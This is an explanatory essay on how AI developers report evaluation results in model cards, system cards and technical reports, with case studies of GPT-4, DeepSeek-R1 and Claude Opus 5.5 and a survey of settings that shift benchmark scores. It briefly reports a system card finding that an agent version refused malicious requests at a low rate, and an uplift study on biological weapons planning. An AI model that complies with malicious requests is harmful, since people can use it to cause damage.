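# How model cards and technical reports present evaluation results

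## The documents that carry evaluation results

AI developers use model cards, system cards and technical reports to describe their models and report how they did on tests. Together with launch announcements, these documents contain most of what outsiders know about the abilities of systems such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models. The developers usually run most of the tests themselves. The term "model card" dates from 2018, when a group of researchers, most of them at Google, proposed a record of one or two pages for every released model. Since then the documents have grown far longer, and the models they describe have changed from programs that do one task to systems that people use for many different tasks.

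### Benchmarks, scores and baselines

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which people use to compare models. A model's score is most often the percentage of tasks it completed. A rival baseline is the score of another model, either a competitor's or the developer's own earlier one, given for comparison. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5.5* (2026) includes all three in a single sentence, which reports that the new model scored 70.6% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a benchmark for coding agents, compared with 10.3% for the older Claude Sonnet 5.

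Some benchmarks yield a rating instead of a percentage. GDPval-AA, which tests real-world work across various occupations, uses the Elo scale, on which only the difference between two ratings is meaningful. *Both Columns, One Vendor* (Maier, 2026), a commentary on the launch of Claude Opus 5.5, lists ratings of 1708 for Claude Opus 5 and 1846 for its successor. Under the standard Elo formula, a lead of d points gives an expected win rate of 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)), so this 138-point lead corresponds to winning about 69% of direct comparisons.

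A baseline needs as much scrutiny as the score compared with it. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that its GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.5 points higher than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of multistep professional work. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026), OpenAI also noted that the leaderboard results for Fable 5.2 exclude nine tasks that used a fallback model, which answers when safeguards stop the first model from answering. The two scores therefore probably cover slightly different sets of tasks. Evaluation settings also affect scores. Anthropic's engineers found in *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) that the computing set-up alone can change a coding score by more than the gap between the leading models.

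### Four kinds of document

| Document | Author | Main readers | Length | Results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch announcement | The company, usually without named authors | Customers, journalists, the public | One web page | Selected capability scores beside those of older or competing models |
| Technical report | The developer's researchers | Other researchers and engineers | Usually tens of pages | Capability scores, with an account of the model's design and training |
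| Model card | The developer | People deciding whether and how to use the model | One or two pages in the original proposal | Performance on the intended task, by group and condition |
| System card | The developer, with contributions from outside testers | Safety researchers, regulators, business customers | 150 pages or more for recent large Anthropic models | Tests of safety and safeguards, often capability scores as well |

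Developers write launch announcements to sell a product. In OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a link to try the new model comes before the first paragraph, the section headings name things a customer might want (professional outputs, web design, cleaner code), and the last section covers prices. A technical report looks like a scientific paper, with an abstract, a description of methods, tables of results and a list of references, but the developer publishes it without prior peer review. It is most useful to readers who want to know how the developer built the model or hope to build a similar one.

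The system card grew out of safety work. OpenAI describes its card for GPT-5.6 as a report on what the company did to understand and reduce the model's safety risks before deployment. Its card for GPT-5.5 states that the results in system cards come from offline tests, away from live use, except where it notes otherwise. Capability scores take up less space than safety. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the chapters on dangerous capabilities, safeguards, the model's behaviour and its possible welfare fill the first 147 pages. The capabilities chapter follows and covers about forty benchmarks, and an appendix gives details that announcements leave out, such as the websites Anthropic blocked during two of the tests. Anthropic also publishes Risk Reports, which assess all of its current models together and do not accompany each release.

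People use the names "model card" and "system card" loosely, so a document's contents are a better guide to its kind than its title. The commentator thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.5*, compared Google's "model card", a brief overview, with Anthropic's, a "150 page book" titled *System Card*. Anthropic has mixed the terms as well. The list of corrections in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 records a change from "model card" to "system card" on one page, but an entry from four days later still refers to the "Opus 4.5 model card".

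### The original model card

Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) set out the first design for model cards in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, which they presented at a conference on fairness in computing in Atlanta in January 2019. They were responding to systematic errors in face recognition, criminal justice and comment moderation systems that companies had sold. These errors were discovered only after the systems were in use and had harmed people. Joy Buolamwini, then a graduate student at MIT, found that commercial face recognition software failed to detect her face, and she and other researchers later showed that such systems made disproportionate errors on darker-skinned women. Buyers had no document to consult beforehand. Makers of electronic components supply datasheets that report a part's performance under different test conditions, and Mitchell and colleagues wanted something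 similar for machine learning.

Their card has nine sections:

1. Model details: who developed the model, when, which version and of what type.
2. Intended use: the uses and users the developer had in mind, and uses that are out of scope.
3. Factors: the groups, instruments and environments across which performance may vary.
4. Metrics: the measures of performance, and why the developer chose them.
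5. Evaluation data: the test datasets and how the developer prepared them.
6. Training data: the same information where possible, or at least its distribution over the relevant groups.
7. Quantitative analyses: the results.
8. Ethical considerations: sensitive data, risks and steps to reduce them.
9. Caveats and recommendations: gaps in the testing and advice to users.

The seventh section is central to the proposal. Mitchell and colleagues asked developers to report results for each factor separately and then for combinations of factors, with confidence intervals where possible. To show why combinations matter, they cited a failed lawsuit against General Motors in 1976. The judges reasoned that a company that hired many women and many Black people could not be discriminating against Black women, but they overlooked that the women it hired were white and the Black people it hired were men.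 Averages over all women or all Black people hide that pattern, and an average test score can similarly hide a model's poor performance on a group such as Black women.

One of their two worked examples is a card for a program that detects smiles in photographs. Its stated uses include adding cartoon smiles to pictures and describing photographs to blind people, and the card rules out using the program to detect emotion. The test data came from CelebA, a public collection of photographs of celebrities, whose annotators had labelled each face by apparent gender and age. For each group, the researchers reported four error rates. Two of them produced the main findings:

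- The false discovery rate is FP / (FP + TP), where FP counts the photographs that the program wrongly labels as smiling and TP those it rightly labels as smiling. This rate was much higher for older men than for any other group, so a "smile" on an older man's face was less trustworthy.
- The false negative rate is FN / (FN + TP), where FN counts the smiling faces that the program misses. This rate was higher for men as a whole.

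Based on these results, Mitchell and colleagues advised that the program might not suit a diverse audience and that further training on pictures of older men might help. A single accuracy figure would have left out both this advice and their note that they had not tested performance by race or skin type, because CelebA had no labels for either. Other researchers had already found disproportionate errors in those categories.

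Mitchell and colleagues wrote that a model card's accuracy depends on the integrity of whoever fills it in. They thought it unlikely that standards could soon prevent misleading presentation of results, and they recommended third-party audits alongside the card. A later reassessment, *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024), raises the concern that such documents may serve practitioners and regulators better than the people a model affects, although Mitchell and colleagues had named those people among the intended readers.

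### Why general-purpose models do not fit

The smile detector does one thing, its developers could list the likely uses, and an error means the same thing in every photograph. Mitchell and colleagues said that their framework could document any trained model and that developers might adapt its sections. But several sections are hard to apply to a model that writes software, answers medical questions and searches the web.

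Intended use is the first section to disappear from the cards of general-purpose models. A developer can write "not suitable for emotion detection" on the card of a smile detector, but a list of suitable and unsuitable uses for a general-purpose model has no natural end. In the Opus 5 card, Anthropic refers readers to a separate usage policy, which covers prohibited uses. To judge whether the model is good enough for a particular job, a buyer has to find a benchmark that resembles the job and hope it is similar enough for the results to apply.

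Metrics and factors are harder to apply to language models. Every output of the smile detector is either right or wrong, so four counts (true and false positives, true and false negatives) describe its whole performance, and researchers can repeat the count for each group of faces. A language model produces essays, code and sequences of actions, each of which needs its own tasks and grading method. For many tasks, such as repairing a program, nobody has defined groups of people by which to divide the results. Some breakdowns by group remain, such as the Opus 5 card's sections on performance in different languages, political even-handedness and social bias in answers to questions, but most scores in a launch table are single averages over a benchmark.

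Readers of the smile card needed little more than its version number to know which program the researchers had tested. A recent card may cover several versions of a model. Anthropic saves several snapshots of a model during training and makes a "helpful-only" version without safeguards for some tests. Unless otherwise noted, the results in the Opus 5 card come from the final snapshot with safeguards on. OpenAI sells GPT-5.5 Pro as a separate product, but it is GPT-5.5 in a setting that does more computation in parallel, and OpenAI generally treats safety results for one as strong evidence about the other.

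Developers have kept least of the original plan in the section on training data. Mitchell and colleagues could name the dataset for the smile detector, whereas Anthropic describes the training data of Opus 5 as a proprietary mix of public internet text, public and private datasets, and data that other models generated. Mitchell and colleagues expected that some companies would keep their data secret, and asked for basic figures in such cases on how the data divides among groups. Developers still use the short card for models that anyone can download, including those on the sharing site Hugging Face. *The Model Openness Framework* (2024), a set of criteria for openly released models, keeps most of the original headings and requires the card itself to carry an open licence.

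### One score from the Claude Opus 5.5 release

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22, 2026, and published a launch announcement and a system card the same day. The reported results included a score on Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1. A team led by Stanford University researchers built this benchmark, which has 70 research tasks from the life, physical, Earth, mathematical and engineering sciences.

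The score is in the comparison table of Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026). According to Maier's transcription, Opus 5.5 completed 58.7% of the tasks and Opus 5 completed 29.0%. The announcement's opening includes neither number, and the paragraph on performance there consists of examples: a tester who converted 680,000 lines of code to a new form in less than a day, and a web application that the model sped up in 39 of 40 attempts.

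The same page gives part of the method. Maier reports that Anthropic produced both figures itself and states that it tested at maximum effort, the setting for how much computation a model spends before it answers. The table apparently also has a footnote for this benchmark. The news site VentureBeat repeated the benchmark names in its launch-day article, *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* (Franzen, 2026), where Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 still has a superscript 3.

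Terminal-Bench-Science's website has a public leaderboard that offers an independent comparison. It lists the scaffold for each entry, which is the software that gives a model its tools and instructions. Opus 5 came first with 30.0% using Anthropic's Claude Code, and GPT-5.6 Sol came second with 22.4% using OpenAI's Codex. The website also gives the number of tasks, 70, so each task is worth about 1.4 points. Neither 29.0% nor 58.7% corresponds to a whole number of tasks, which suggests that Anthropic averaged over repeated attempts.

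These details make it possible to judge an objection from Maier, who argued that a doubling in a half-step release means either remarkable progress or a baseline measured under conditions that did not suit the older model. Maier also said that Anthropic does not give the effort level behind the Opus 5 column, and called the table the only public measurement of how good Opus 5 is. That last claim is wrong for this benchmark. The leaderboard has a score for Opus 5 within one point of Anthropic's, so there is no sign that Anthropic understated the older model's score. Chance is also an unlikely explanation for the gain. On a test of 70 independent tasks, the standard error of a score, a measure of how far chance alone might move it, is at most √(0.25/70), or about 6 percentage points. If the errors in the two scores are independent, the standard error of the difference is at most √(6² + 6²),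 or about 8.5 points, and the gap of 29.7 points is about 3.5 times that. The effort question remains open because the older model may have run at a lower setting in both tests.

The announcement also gives little detail about the outside testing. Near the top, Anthropic mentions that external evaluators, including the research organisation METR, tested Opus 5.5 before release, but METR's testing covered much less than a casual reader might suppose. The terms are in the system card and in a copy that METR (2026) put on its website. METR had access to the model for ten business days under an unpaid agreement and used five tasks to test its capabilities. It looked at whether the model might greatly speed up AI research at Anthropic. It did not try to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies, and it did not assess whether the model had particular alignment properties, that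 is, whether it behaves as its developers intend. METR drafted the description of its testing, Anthropic had the chance to review and edit it, and METR approved the final version.

In the opening of its announcement, Anthropic calls Opus 5.5 its strongest model to date on an automated audit of behaviour. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model also includes less flattering results. Its summary reports that when Opus 5.5 was tested as an agent, without the extra safeguards Anthropic applies in production, it refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models evaluated.

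Developers sometimes revise these documents after publication, when journalists and competitors may already have copied the numbers. Four days after its first round of corrections to the Opus 4.6 card, Anthropic changed a score on MMMU-Pro, a test of questions that involve images, from 70.7% to 70.6%. It had made a more important correction earlier, to its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5. According to the changelog, Anthropic replaced a chart of scores on the public test set of ARC-AGI-1, a benchmark of visual puzzles, with a chart of scores on a semi-private set, as reported by the organisation behind the benchmark. Anthropic also withdrew its statement that it had trained only on the public training puzzles, because the training data had also included puzzles from the public test set.

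## From peer-reviewed papers to self-published reports

Two of the papers behind today's language models were peer reviewed, meaning that other researchers in the field read them and advised on whether to publish them. Google researchers presented BERT at a conference in 2019, and OpenAI researchers presented GPT-3 at another in 2020. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 was not peer reviewed and left out most of what the earlier papers had disclosed about how their models were built. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) says that press releases and company blog posts have largely replaced peer-reviewed papers as the main way to establish and compare what models can do.

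### BERT, GPT-3 and GPT-4

BERT handled tasks such as classifying sentences and answering questions about a passage. Its developers reported that the larger version had 340 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and was trained on English Wikipedia and a collection of books. Google also released the weights, the final values of those parameters, so anyone could run the model and check its scores.

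GPT-3 was about 500 times larger, with 175 billion parameters, and OpenAI sold access to it instead of releasing the weights. The paper nevertheless described the model's structure, the share of training data from each of five sources and the amount of computation. The researchers also admitted that a bug had left some overlap between the training data and the benchmarks, and that training the model again would have cost too much. Both papers appeared online months before the conferences, so publishing before review was not new in 2023. With GPT-4, OpenAI departed from earlier practice by releasing a major model with far less information and no later review.

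The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) disclosed that GPT-4 was a Transformer, like BERT and GPT-3, trained on data from public sources and licensed providers and then adjusted using human feedback. Citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models", OpenAI withheld the hardware, the amount of computation used in training, the training method, how the dataset was constructed, and other details of the architecture, including the model's size. OpenAI said it planned to share more technical details with third parties who could advise it on how to weigh these considerations against the scientific value of openness.

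OpenAI kept to this policy even where it wanted to demonstrate its methods. One section of the report describes how OpenAI used much smaller models to predict GPT-4's final loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. It fitted the curve L(C) = aC^b + c, where C is training compute and a, b and c are constants, to models that had used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The chart shows that the prediction was very accurate, but it gives compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's, so readers can't tell how much compute GPT-4 used.

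The report gives more detail about test results. OpenAI gave GPT-4 many exams written for people, including a simulated bar exam on which it scored in about the top 10% of test takers. The company also reported poor results, such as a rating below the fifth percentile on the programming contest site Codeforces and a 2 out of 5 on the Advanced Placement English literature exam. OpenAI checked whether the training data contained any of the exam questions, scored each exam with and without those questions, and reported the lower score.

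The omissions still limit what readers can conclude from these scores. Without knowing the training compute, they cannot tell how much of GPT-4's lead over GPT-3.5 came from better methods and how much from more compute. The missing dataset matters more for evaluation, because a model trained on a test's questions may score well by reproducing memorized answers. OpenAI disclosed that it had trained GPT-4 on part of the training set of GSM-8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems on which the model scored 92.0%. It also found that portions of another benchmark, BIG-bench, had accidentally entered the training data, and it dropped BIG-bench from the results. Without the dataset, readers cannot check whether OpenAI found all such cases.

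### What peer reviewers check

A reviewer works mainly from the manuscript. To assess a claim that a model performs well, the reviewer considers whether the tests fit the claim, whether competing systems were tested fairly, whether the statistics are sound and whether another team could repeat the work from the description. Reviewers can ask for missing results, and an editor or conference chair can reject the paper if the response is inadequate.

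The GPT-4 report says that OpenAI predicted GPT-4's results on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, before training finished. OpenAI excluded the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty and showed a chart for only the third-easiest group. According to the report, the predictions for the other five groups were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems. A peer reviewer would probably have asked for the other five charts, which would have taken little space and let readers check this claim.

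Reviewers also check statistical choices. In a July 2024 article, *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?*, Lawrence Chan criticised OpenAI's analysis of an experiment on whether GPT-4 helps people plan biological weapons. OpenAI had divided the work into five stages, from coming up with an idea to releasing the agent, and compared people with and without access to GPT-4. Students with access did better at three stages and experts at all five, but OpenAI reported no statistically significant effect.

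This result depended on a correction for multiple tests. If a researcher runs five independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^5, or about 23%. Researchers often correct for this by dividing the significance threshold by the number of tests, which lowers it here from 5% to 1%. Chan argued that OpenAI should not have applied such a correction because the five stages were parts of a single task, and that the combined scores showed a significant benefit for experts. The correction is reasonable for testing whether GPT-4 helps at some particular stage, but Chan has the better argument on whether it makes the whole task easier, and that question matters more for safety. A reviewer could have asked for both analyses before publication.

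Reviewers do not normally rerun the experiments. Most are unpaid and have several papers to read within a few weeks, and few have the equipment to train a large model. The reviewers of the GPT-3 paper did not have the model's weights and could not have repeated training that cost millions of dollars. They also could not have found the overlap between the training data and the benchmarks if the researchers had not disclosed it, because they did not have the training data. Peer review therefore gives readers some assurance that the reasoning is sound and the description adequate, but they usually have to trust the researchers for the scores.

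### DeepSeek-R1 in *Nature*

The Chinese company DeepSeek posted a paper on its commercial reasoning model R1 in January 2025, and the journal *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version on September 17 of that year. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, a reprint of an article by the *Nature* reporter Elizabeth Gibney, calls R1 the first major large language model thought to have undergone peer review. That is true only under a narrow meaning of "major", since conference reviewers had already accepted the papers on BERT and GPT-3, but none of the other leading chatbots of 2025 had clearly been peer reviewed before R1.

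The company's main scientific claim concerned a version called R1-Zero. As *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains, the researchers started with an existing model and trained it by reinforcement learning, a method that rewards good results, without showing it worked solutions. For each question, the model wrote 16 answers. A program gave every answer a reward r, based on whether the final result was correct and in the required format, and converted it into an "advantage":

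A = (r − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training then made answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct, and each correct answer scores 1 and each wrong one 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Rare successes on hard questions therefore have a large effect on the model.

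R1-Zero's output mixed English with Chinese and was hard to read, so the researchers trained R1 on thousands of examples of conversational reasoning before reinforcement learning, and on more examples afterwards. Press accounts that describe R1 as the product of reinforcement learning alone fit R1-Zero better.

Between January and September, DeepSeek changed the paper in several ways:

- **Descriptions of the model.** In response to the reviewers, the team cut back on language that made the model sound human. It did not remove all of it. The revised text still includes an "aha moment", in which R1-Zero stops and reconsiders a solution, and still praises the "power and beauty" of reinforcement learning.
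- **Training data.** The reviewers' comments also led the team to clarify technical details, including the kinds of data it had used. The revised text mentions, for example, 66,000 pairs of answers for teaching the model to be helpful.
- **Safety.** The first version had no section on safety, and the team added information about it in response to the reviewers. The revised text describes a set of 106,000 prompts with answers labelled safe or unsafe, which DeepSeek used to train a second model that scored R1's responses.
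- **Cost.** The supplementary material gave the cost of training R1 for the first time: $294,000.
- **A main result.** The first version gave R1-Zero an average score of 71.0% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for American high-school students. The revised figure is 77.9%. The competition has 30 problems, so the difference amounts to about two more correct answers.

The last two changes may have had nothing to do with the reviewers. DeepSeek's revised text reports that R1-Zero's performance jumped late in training, when the researchers doubled the maximum length of its answers, and this may account for the higher score. DeepSeek had already spent about $6 million on the model from which R1 was built, so the $294,000 is less than 5% of the total, not the full cost, as headlines about a model trained for $300,000 suggested.

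The reviewers also asked whether DeepSeek had trained R1 on the output of OpenAI's models, which benchmark scores could not settle. Media reports in January 2025 had suggested that OpenAI researchers believed it had. DeepSeek told the reviewers that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. It acknowledged that the underlying model had been trained on web pages containing many answers from OpenAI's systems, but said it had not included them on purpose. DeepSeek did not publish the training data, so the reviewers could not check the denial directly. Lewis Tunstall, an engineer at Hugging Face who reviewed the paper, told Gibney that complete certainty was impossible, but that other laboratories' attempts to replicate the work suggested DeepSeek's method could succeed without copying.

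The paper's claims therefore rest on quite different kinds of evidence:

| Claim | How outsiders can check it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| R1's benchmark scores | Run the released weights on the same tests | Anyone with enough computing power can repeat them |
| Rewards for correct answers can teach a model to reason | Train another model by the same method | Replication attempts by other laboratories support it |
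| R1 did not copy reasoning from OpenAI's models | Examine the training data | DeepSeek's statement and indirect support from the replications |
| Training R1 cost $294,000 | Examine computing records | DeepSeek's own figure |

Peer review contributed most to the third and fourth rows, where it prompted or coincided with statements missing from the preprint. The evidence for the first two came largely from DeepSeek's decision, before *Nature* was involved, to release the weights and describe the method. Subbarao Kambhampati, another reviewer, said in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* that by submitting to review the company "basically showed its hand", allowing others to verify and improve its algorithms.

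Some researchers thought the review had not gone far enough. In *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper*, a specialist in AI governance welcomed the publication but asked what criteria people should use to judge a large model when its developer presents it as a scientific achievement. The question is fair, because readers may easily take a journal's acceptance of a paper about a model as approval of the model itself. The same researcher published a longer critique of the study's methods, ethical governance and scientific claims in another journal, *Discover Artificial Intelligence*.

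### Open weights and disclosure

DeepSeek is one of many developers that release their models' weights. Among 139 model releases in 2025 by eleven developers, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral, Baack and colleagues counted 94 with open weights and 35 that were closed. The other ten were fully open source, which usually means the developer also published the training data and code.

Open weights make a self-published score much easier to check. A sceptic can download the model, run the same benchmark and compare the results, even years later. With a closed model, the sceptic has to use the developer's service, and the developer can change or withdraw the model. Chan gives the example of code-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3.5 that did better than its predecessor on every benchmark. By 2024 outside researchers could no longer test it, so they can't check any published comparison with it.

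Independent teams can also apply tests that the developer did not choose. Huan Sun of Ohio State University and colleagues tested R1 on ScienceAgentBench, a set of scientific tasks such as analysing and plotting data. R1 was among the best models in its balance of ability and cost, though it did not have the highest accuracy.

Open weights do not show what data a model was trained on, and open and closed developers differ less in what they disclose about that data. DeepSeek describes its training method in far more detail than OpenAI did for GPT-4, down to the number of questions in each training step, but it has not published R1's training data. Anthropic likewise described the data behind Claude Opus 5 only in general terms in 2026. Someone who suspects that a model was trained on a benchmark's answers can look for signs of this in its behaviour but cannot search the training data.

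The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run from Stanford University, was set up to compare such disclosures. Its first edition, in 2023, rated ten developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators covering the resources behind a model, the model itself and its use after release. Several indicators concern evaluation, such as whether outsiders can reproduce a developer's capability tests and whether a third party has tested the model. The index measures openness, so a developer can earn a point for explaining how it ran a test even if no one has confirmed the result.

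Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, part of the 2025 edition, shows how hard disclosures can be to interpret. It includes DeepSeek's statement that the model underlying R1 was trained only on ordinary web pages and e-books, with no synthetic text deliberately added, and another that the company obtains proprietary datasets from third-party providers under signed agreements. Both can be true if the licensed data went into other models or consisted of e-books. Readers can tell what went into a particular model only if the disclosure names that model.

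### The case for self-publication

The most practical argument for self-publication is speed. At prominent AI conferences, publication usually comes five to six months after the submission deadline, according to Baack and colleagues. The R1 paper took about eight months to go from preprint to journal. Anthropic released at least three versions of Claude Opus in the first nine months of 2026. If customers had to wait for a reviewed paper on each version, it might not appear until the next one was on sale.

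The R1 paper offers a partial answer, because DeepSeek published first and went through review later. Researchers didn't have to wait for the journal to use the work. Sun said in September 2025 that almost all of that year's work on reinforcement learning in language models might have drawn on R1 in some way. Review after release can correct the scientific record and add information that the developer left out, but it does much less for a customer who chose a model in the first month after its release.

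OpenAI's safety argument is strongest for training methods. A detailed recipe for a powerful model could help others build one without safeguards, and a company cannot take it back after publishing it. The argument is much weaker for evaluation settings. The number of attempts a model had at each problem, for example, would help readers interpret a score but would do little to help someone copy the model. Tunstall also sees secrecy as a safety problem, since outsiders who know little about how developers build their systems find it "very hard to evaluate whether these systems pose risks".

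Giving outside testers confidential access is a possible compromise. OpenAI proposed something like it in the GPT-4 report, and METR's testing of Claude Opus 5.5 followed a similar pattern. This protects secrets, but the developer usually chooses the testers and decides how long they have and what they may see, whereas a journal editor chooses reviewers independently.

Self-published documents can also hold more than a conference paper, whose main text is typically limited to around ten pages. The GPT-4 report included dozens of exam results. However, journals and conferences also accept supplementary material, where DeepSeek put the cost of R1 and much of its technical detail. Extra length also doesn't replace peer review, because a developer can write 200 pages and still leave out the one setting that explains a score, with no reviewer to insist on including it.

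Competition is the most candid of OpenAI's reasons and the hardest to rebut. A company that reveals its methods puts itself at a disadvantage and helps all its rivals, so each company has reason to stay silent even if the field would gain from openness. DeepSeek disclosed a great deal and still attracted users, who had downloaded R1 from Hugging Face 10.9 million times by September 2025. But DeepSeek gave its weights away, and a business that depends on selling access to a closed model has more to lose from disclosure.

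The same commercial pressure should make readers careful with the results. Chan advises them to separate specific claims from general ones. Chan considers outright fraud rare and specific statements about benchmark scores "almost always correct", but finds the broad claims built on them often misleading. One of Chan's examples is PaLM, which Google announced as better than all publicly available models on many language tasks. Versions of PaLM scored 69.6% on MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, compared with 65% for OpenAI's code-davinci-002. But code-davinci-002 was substantially better at coding and mathematics, so it was the better choice for a customer who wanted help with programming, despite its lower MMLU score. It also improved when users asked it to reason in steps, which often made PaLM worse.

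## How a score is produced and which settings go unreported

The comparison of PaLM with code-davinci-002 depended partly on the choice of prompt. Evaluators also choose the model version, the tools and scaffold, the effort setting, the limits on length and time, and the number of attempts. They then decide how to extract, grade and average the answers. Some of these choices can change a score by tens of points, and developers often publish a score without saying what they chose.

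### From the model to its answers

A model's name doesn't fully identify what an evaluator tested. Developers sell several dated versions under one name, and companies that host open-weight models sometimes run compressed copies, which store each weight with fewer digits to save memory. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (Verma, 2026) compared Alibaba's Qwen3-14B with a compressed copy. The copy solved five fewer of 164 programming problems, a drop of 3 points, and its scores on general knowledge and school mathematics changed by less than a point. A compressed model from Mistral showed no loss on any of the three tests, so the drop may be due to chance or a fault in that one copy.

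A score also depends on how the evaluator accesses the model. *Why benchmarking is hard*, an article by the research group Epoch AI, describes running several open models through different hosting companies on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions. Every model's score differed between companies. Some companies returned answers that broke off early. One never received the effort setting, so low, medium and high effort gave the same score. The Chinese developer MiniMax has reported a 23-point difference on tau-bench, a test of customer-service agents, between its own programming interface and the standard one.

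Epoch AI compared four public code libraries for running GPQA Diamond and found that each used a different prompt. The libraries also differed in their default temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses each word, with defaults of 0, 0.5 and 1.0. When Epoch AI varied the prompt and temperature for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss, average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, a difference that chance could produce on the benchmark's 198 questions.

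Older or smaller models can be far more sensitive to the prompt, especially when it contains worked examples. Verma gave Qwen3-8B the same five examples in five different orders before the same 1,000 MMLU questions, and its scores ranged from 35.8% to 69.8%. Epoch AI considers prompts a minor factor for modern reasoning models on simple benchmarks, but a major one for agents, whose prompts also explain how to use tools.

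Tools such as a web browser or a Python interpreter let a model look up facts and check calculations. But a model with web access may also find the test's questions and answers online, which would spoil the test. Few evaluators measure the effect of tools alone, since tools usually come as part of a scaffold. On SWE-bench Verified, in which models repair faults in real software, Epoch AI found that changing the scaffold moved GPT-5's score by up to 11% and Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15%. The scaffold has less effect when most tasks are already easy for the model. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), DeepSeek's report on one of its own models, gives similar results for three scaffolds on Terminal-Bench 2.1, though the choice of scaffold still mattered at least as much as the effort setting.

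Effort settings have no common scale across models. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026), a study of eight models, lists none, low, medium, high and xhigh for GPT-5.6, but only low, high and max for Kimi K3. "High" is therefore the fourth of five settings on GPT-5.6 and the second of three on Kimi K3.

More effort usually raises a score, but not always. *SWE-Test* (2026), a benchmark for finding security flaws in software, tested the Chinese model GLM-5.1 at three effort settings. When the model received feedback on its attempts, it succeeded in 25.0% of trials at low effort, 28.3% at medium and 38.3% at high. Without feedback, the figures were 6.7%, 3.3% and 18.3%. Each figure comes from 60 trials, so the dip at medium effort is a difference of two successes and may be due to chance. But DeepSeek saw similar dips when it tested its model on six combinations of scaffold and coding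 benchmark. The model wrote more at each higher effort setting in all six, but in most of them its score levelled off or fell somewhere in the middle.

Evaluators also limit how many tokens (words or pieces of words) a model may write. A tight limit can make a capable model score poorly. Verma tested Qwen3-8B on the 1,319 problems of GSM8K, the school mathematics benchmark, changing only the limit. At 256 tokens per answer, the model scored 51.6%, and 59% of its answers were cut off. At 1,024 tokens, it scored 93.2%. Raising the limit to 4,096 changed only seven answers and did not improve the score. In a separate run with the model's reasoning mode on, a 256-token limit left no room for an answer after the reasoning, and the score was 8.4%.

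Agents that work for hours need far larger budgets. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI for the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. They estimated the budget that evaluators typically allow on each of five benchmarks, raised it, and measured the average gain:

| Benchmark | Subject | Typical budget (tokens) | Extended budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
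|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Work at a command line | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software repair | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (hard questions) | Medicine | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

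The FrontierMath figure is the least certain, because McFadyen and colleagues used only 12 problems and the gain varied widely between models. Newer models generally reached higher scores at large budgets, so a benchmark with a small fixed budget may understate the progress from one model to the next.

An agent's score also depends on the computer it works on. Anthropic ran one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six allowances of processing power and memory, from strict enforcement of the benchmark's recommendations to no limit. The success rate was 6 points higher with no limit than with strict enforcement. Up to about three times the recommended resources, the extra resources mainly prevented crashes, and scores did not change significantly. Beyond that, the model could solve tasks in ways that had been impossible, such as by installing large software packages. On SWE-bench, whose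 tasks need less memory, five times the baseline memory added only 1.5 points. The Terminal-Bench team later used Anthropic's method to set the limits for Terminal-Bench 4.0.

### Pass@k and majority vote

Models give different answers when asked the same question twice, so the number of attempts affects the score. Pass@k is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least one of k attempts. Evaluators usually run more attempts than k and calculate the result. If a model makes n attempts at a task and c of them are correct, then

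pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the chance that k attempts, picked at random from the n, are all wrong.

Suppose a model makes 10 attempts and gets 3 right. Then pass@1 is 1 − C(7,1)/C(10,1) = 1 − 7/10, or 30%. There are 252 ways to pick five attempts from the ten and 21 ways to pick five from the seven wrong ones, so pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 92%. Pass@8 would be 100%, because any eight of the ten attempts must include a correct one.

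The benchmark score is the average of these results over all tasks. It depends on how the successes are spread across tasks, so a reader can't work out pass@5 from pass@1 alone, or the reverse. A model that always solves 30% of tasks and never solves the rest has a pass@1 of 30%, and so does a model that solves every task in 3 of 10 attempts. At pass@5, the first model still scores 30%, while the second scores 92%.

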